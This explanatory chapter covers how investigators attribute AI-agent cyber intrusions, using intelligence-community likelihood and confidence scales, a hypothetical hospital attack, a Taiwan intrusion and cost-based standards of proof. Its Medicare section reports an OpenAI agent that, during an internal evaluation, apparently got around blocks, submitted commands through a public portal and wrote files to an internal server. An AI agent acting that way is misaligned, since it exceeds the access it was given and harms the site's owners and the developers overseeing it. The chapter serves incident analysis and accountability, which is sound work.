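If an analyst reports "high confidence" that OpenAI ran the agents on the German wiki, a reader could take this to mean that the claim is very probable, that the evidence is good, or both. In the written finding, the analyst therefore has to state the probability and the quality of the evidence separately. The analyst also has to specify which of the five claims, from whether AI was used to who is answerable, the finding covers.

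### Probability and confidence

*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) sets the standard for US intelligence analysts. It is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Under the directive, *likelihood* is how probable a claim is, and *confidence* is how sound the basis for that probability is. Confidence depends on the logic, the quantity and quality of the source material, and how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

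In the wiki case, the probability that OpenAI was running the agents itself was 86 per cent with the full matrix, but only 44 per cent without most of the evidence from the wiki's server. An analyst on 4 September could have written that OpenAI was probably running the agents, and added in a second sentence that confidence was moderate because the judgement relied heavily on one server's logs.

ODNI gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and strongly discourages mixing them. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) has a similar scale, with approximate figures.

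| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
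| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

A 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK one. The UK scale also has gaps, so 78 per cent has no term, though few analysts could tell it from 75 per cent. British analysts use words instead of numbers so that their judgements don't look too precise. An attribution team can avoid most misunderstandings by giving both the term and the number, as in "likely (about 70 per cent)".

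British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For an AI case, this explanation may be more useful than the rating because readers can act on it. For example, a reader who learns that nobody has yet asked the hosting company for its traffic records can request them.

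#### The 2018 guide to cyber attribution

US intelligence officials also have a guide specifically for computer attacks, *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018). ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* page describes it as a collection of good practice with a simple scheme for describing attribution when information is incomplete or contradictory. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises the approach as combining evidence about the attacker's methods, malware, servers and likely intent with outside sources such as security companies' reports. Shared AI models make attackers' methods less distinctive, and knowing why someone robbed a hospital doesn't help to identify the model they used.

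The guide's three confidence levels resemble legal standards of proof:

- *High*: the investigators have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative.
- *Moderate*: the evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives are possible.
- *Low*: the evidence points to someone, but there are significant gaps.

These definitions don't fit well with ICD 203, because "no viable alternative" is largely a statement about probability. Suppose an outside auditor confirms that Northlake's records are complete and contain no calls that match the hospital attack. Under ICD 203, the investigators could say that Northlake was very unlikely to have served the model, and add that they had high confidence in that judgement. A reader who knows only the 2018 guide might see "high confidence" beside Northlake's name and conclude that Northlake did serve the model. A public finding should therefore define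 its terms.

### Findings for the hospital case

The hospital's investigators earlier estimated a 70 per cent chance that the model was Heron alone. They gave a 35 per cent chance that it was Heron served by Northlake, and a 28 per cent chance that it was Heron served by the cloud company. Suppose they also put the chance of AI use at 97 per cent, and that the other figures already allow for the 3 per cent chance that no AI was used. The table gives a possible finding for each claim.

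| Claim | Finding | Confidence in the basis | Strongest surviving rival | What would change the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | An AI almost certainly issued the commands | High: the hospital's own logs show rapid, varied responses to unexpected errors | A person using elaborate scripts | A script that reproduces the same responses |
| Model | Likely the Heron family | Moderate: the scripts resemble Heron's in a test on similar material, but the test covered few unlisted models | A modified open-weight model that resembles Heron | A better match with another model, or the discovery that someone added Heron's name later |
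| Provider | Not identified; Northlake leads at 35 per cent | Low: the main evidence is a log on the attacker's server | The cloud company, at 28 per cent | Matching usage data at either company, or the hosting company's traffic records |
| Deployment | Unknown | No judgement to rate | An attacker's account, a stolen account and an internal test all remain possible | An account whose request times and token counts match the attack |
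| Responsible party | Unknown | No judgement to rate | Many | Evidence of identity from outside the attacker's own files |

The investigators could publish a short version:

> An AI almost certainly carried out the intrusion. The model was likely from the Heron family (about 70 per cent). Confidence in the judgement about the model is moderate, because the comparison covered few unlisted models. The strongest alternative is a modified open-weight model that resembles Heron. The provider, the account and the person responsible are unknown. Matching usage records at Northlake or its cloud reseller could identify the provider and the account, but would not by themselves show who was using it.

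Northlake is the leading candidate for the provider, but its 35 per cent probability falls in the "unlikely" band. Reporting only one of these facts would mislead most readers, so the investigators need to give both, or the two percentages. They also shouldn't use "unknown" to avoid a hard question, since ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. If a decision-maker asks which company to contact first, 35 per cent against 28 is a useful answer.

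Investigators of a real intrusion in Taiwan reached a similarly limited finding. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a system of up to eight agents that spent four days in July 2026 attacking the Taiwanese government, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company Dream described the attack as nearly autonomous but couldn't determine which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-agent intrusion but didn't name a source. This left room for later evidence and avoided a guess about the model that the public might have had to unlearn.

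### The Australian Medicare portal

On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a public website for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026) reports him saying that the agent had found a way around blocks, gained unauthorised access to non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had been looking for answers about Australia in an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend". The company found no evidence that the models had accessed patient records.

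Outside evidence had already linked OpenAI to similar activity in Australia, and the company's statement largely settled which provider and deployment were involved, but not what the agent had done. Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported in The Record that the agent might not have needed to break in. Archived copies of the portal's code showed that the site sent visitors to a guest address that required no login.

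The archive also contained possible innocent explanations for two of Albanese's other details. The internal file names might have come from a file the site showed to every visitor. The files written to the server might have been chart images, which the portal had been creating on request since at least 2018. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

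These details therefore did little to show whether the agent broke in or used a badly configured site as the site allowed. The agent's activity logs could have shown which happened, but as of 25 September neither OpenAI nor the government had released any.

An email that ministers later released makes a break-in seem more likely. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on reporting by the Guardian, describes what OpenAI told the government on 10 September: one of its models had submitted instructions through the portal's public interface and got the server to carry them out, without needing a private login. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate this, so the email is better evidence than the file names. It is also compatible with Martin's discovery, because an agent could enter through an open guest address and then misuse what it found there. The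 portal normally generated reports for visitors, so the important question is whether the agent sent requests the portal was meant to accept or commands of its own.

"An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare" combines the claim that OpenAI was involved with the claim that its agent hacked the portal. A reader who later hears that the portal needed no login may doubt that OpenAI was involved, although nobody disputed its involvement. OpenAI's admission could also make the hacking claim seem proven. A careful statement on 25 September would have said that OpenAI's agents almost certainly accessed the portal during an internal evaluation, and that it was unclear whether they had bypassed a security control. After the email, the statement could have changed "unclear" to "likely" and named the release of the logs as the thing most likely to change that judgement.

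### Who should make the finding

The Congressional Research Service ranks cyber attributions partly by who makes them. US court findings, indictments and official statements come first, followed by security companies' reports, then news reports citing unnamed officials. Victims' claims count as conjecture. This ranking is reasonable for listing attacks that the US government has blamed on someone, but less suitable for judging AI cases. A similar Australian ranking would put Albanese's description above archived code that anyone could check. It would also have no obvious place for an AI company reporting on its own agents.

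It makes more sense to rely on whoever can see the evidence for each claim. The provider can see evidence about the model and the account, the victim can see what happened on its systems, and governments may have intercepted messages or human sources that point to the people responsible. None of them can make the whole finding alone, and each has reasons to slant its part.

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, proposed an independent body to attribute cyber-operations. It reviewed 19 well-known incidents and found no standard method for assessing evidence and no common scale of confidence. Some victims and investigators never published a finding. When others did, the public was often suspicious and asked for more evidence.

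RAND's proposed body of companies and other non-state members would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence, but would have no power to punish anyone. Davis and colleagues left states out because governments often make accusations for political reasons and keep the evidence secret to protect their sources. They accepted that the body would fail in some cases that only government intelligence could solve, but argued that private researchers had solved many others without such intelligence.

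For AI cases, the bigger problem would be getting provider records. A body with no right to demand them would depend on invitations, like the one METR received from OpenAI, and the company could set the dates and scope. Member companies could also have conflicts of interest. Microsoft, for example, sponsored the RAND study, and it now resells AI models and owns the cloud from which nearly all the wiki edits came. An AI version of the body would need to exclude companies from decisions about their own cases. It would also need them to agree, before any incident, to preserve logs and hand them over on request. A law could require the same of companies that refused to join, but it would not help when an attacker runs a model on their own machine.

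### Publishing the evidence

An accusation without evidence is easy to reject, and Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut argue that accused states exploit this. C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018) reports that at an international meeting, a Russian official told the US State Department's top cyber official that North Korea wasn't responsible for an attack because nobody had provided enough evidence. Published details also help other organisations defend themselves and let outsiders find mistakes, as they did with the Medicare portal's code.

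Governments may also have to withhold some of the evidence to protect an informant or a way of intercepting messages. Jim Richberg, who managed cyber intelligence at ODNI, told C4ISRNET that this need not prevent an accusation. Officials could say that they had moderate confidence because of something about the attacker's servers, without revealing how they had seen it. But readers then have to trust the officials, which is the problem RAND's proposal was meant to solve.

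Privacy matters especially in AI cases because prompts can contain almost anything. In the OALABS case, a software developer's innocent projects were in the same logs as the attacks. If the hospital's attackers had asked Heron to sort the stolen patient records, the prompts would contain medical data.

Publishing evidence can also show forgers what to copy. Suppose investigators explain that a little-known request tag convinced them that an attacker had used Heron. In the earlier planting example, the tag favoured Heron by 73 to 1 when the chance of planting was 1 per cent. If publicity raises that chance to 10 per cent, the tag favours Heron by only about 8 to 1 in the next case. Investigators lose much less by publishing evidence that is hard to forge even when forgers know about it, such as a match between the victim's logs and the provider's.

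The hospital's investigators could publish their hypotheses, the main items of evidence, who controlled each record and how the result changes without that record. They could show the prompts and the tag details to an independent reviewer, and publish hashes of the withheld files so that any later change could be detected. Readers could then check much of the reasoning, though they would still have to trust the reviewer about the rest.

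### How much proof each action needs

A wrong attribution can do harm long after someone corrects it. After the attack on TV5Monde in April 2015, the false Islamic State branding raised fears about that group's abilities, according to Davis and colleagues. The security company FireEye linked the attack to APT28 only in June. In an AI case, the real provider's logs could expire in that time. The wrongly accused company might also lose customers, and an innocent account holder might lose access to a service they depend on.

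Saying nothing also has drawbacks. Richberg compares public attribution to a "No Trespassing" sign, and thinks victims who never object risk making the behaviour seem acceptable. If nobody identifies the account behind an attack, the provider can't close it. Lee argues that this already happens with Chinese models because their makers don't report criminal misuse, so hackers can go unnoticed.

The right standard of proof depends on which of these costs is greater. Let *W* be the cost of acting on a finding that turns out to be wrong, and *M* the cost of failing to act on one that is right. If the finding has probability *p*, acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *p* × *M*, which means when:

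*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The costs in the next table are invented, but they show how far the standard can move.

| Action | Claim it depends on | *W* to *M* | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a company to preserve its records | Provider | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Warn other hospitals about the technique | None of the five, only that the attack happened as described | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Suspend an account during an investigation | Deployment | 1 to 3 | 25% |
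| Publicly name a company as the provider | Provider | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Impose sanctions | Responsible party | 49 to 1 | 98% |

With Northlake at 35 per cent and the cloud company at 28, the investigators should ask both to preserve their records but should not publicly name either. The formula treats acting and not acting as the only choices, but investigators can often wait for more evidence. Waiting makes sense before imposing sanctions, but much less sense before asking a company to preserve logs it may delete within 30 days.

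Different actions also depend on different claims, as Lin argued in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. A 99 per cent probability that the model was Heron doesn't justify sanctions against anyone, because it doesn't identify who used the model.

International law gives states another reason for caution. A state may respond to another state's unlawful act with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful. CCDCOE notes that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country itself acts unlawfully, even if its attribution was reasonable. Yet there is no settled standard of proof for attributing cyber-attacks in peacetime. In *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, Jeremy Davis proposes separate standards by which others could judge a victim state's attribution and its response. Australia's position in 2020 was that it would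 attribute unlawful cyber activity to other states at its sole discretion and on its own judgement.

Warnings to victims need much less proof, and OpenAI's handling of the Medicare incident shows how waiting for a full account can delay them. The agent accessed the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this in mid-August. OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies the details, so it didn't write until 10 September, and then to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In August, OpenAI could have told the agency that one of its models had probably accessed the portal and that it didn't yet know exactly how, and advised the agency to preserve its logs.
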